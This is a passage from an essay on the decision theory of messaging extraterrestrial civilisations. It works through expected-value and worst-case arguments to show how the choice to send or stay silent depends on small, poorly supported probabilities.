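The proof fails because Turing's result concerns an infinite set of questions. A single yes-or-no question always has a program that answers it correctly, either the one that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no", but nobody knows which of the two is right. A weaker version of Haqq-Misra's practical point still holds. A moratorium that lasts until we know whether contact is safe may have to last until someone detects a civilisation, and even a detection might not answer the question. He describes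 three possible policies: assuming that contact would be harmful, assuming that it would be beneficial, or assuming that neither is likely and continuing both to listen and to send until one of them succeeds.

An example can show how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose that a message reaches a civilisation that would otherwise never have noticed Earth. A friendly reply is worth 1, destruction is worth −10,000, and staying silent is worth 0. If h is the chance that the recipient is hostile and able to attack, and all other recipients are friendly, sending is worth on average

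(1 − h) − 10,000h = 1 − 10,001h.

This is positive if h is below about 0.01 per cent. Caballero's figure of 0.0014 per cent gives +0.86, so humanity should send. If invasions stop declining, Caballero's method gives 0.028 per cent, the average is −1.8, and humanity should stay silent. The decision depends on whether a fifty-year trend among human states would continue for 260 years on a planet that nobody has seen. (The chance that the message reaches anyone makes the stakes smaller but doesn't change which side wins, unless the stakes become so small that the expense of transmitting decides the matter.)

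A worst-case rule avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities. If only sending a message could end in destruction, the rule recommends silence even if h is one in a trillion. But its advice depends on which outcomes people consider. A hostile civilisation might find Earth anyway, by detecting Earth's radar or atmosphere, so silence could end in destruction too. The worst outcomes are then equally bad, and the rule no longer favours either choice.

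Calculating averages raises the same difficulty with benefits. Baum and colleagues mention that a friendly civilisation might explain how to avoid a technological catastrophe. Suppose there is a 0.03 per cent chance that its reply would save humanity from destruction. That adds 3 to the value of a friendly reply, which makes sending worth about +1.2 even with h at 0.028 per cent. The 0.03 per cent is no better supported by evidence than the 0.028 per cent, yet including it reverses the decision.
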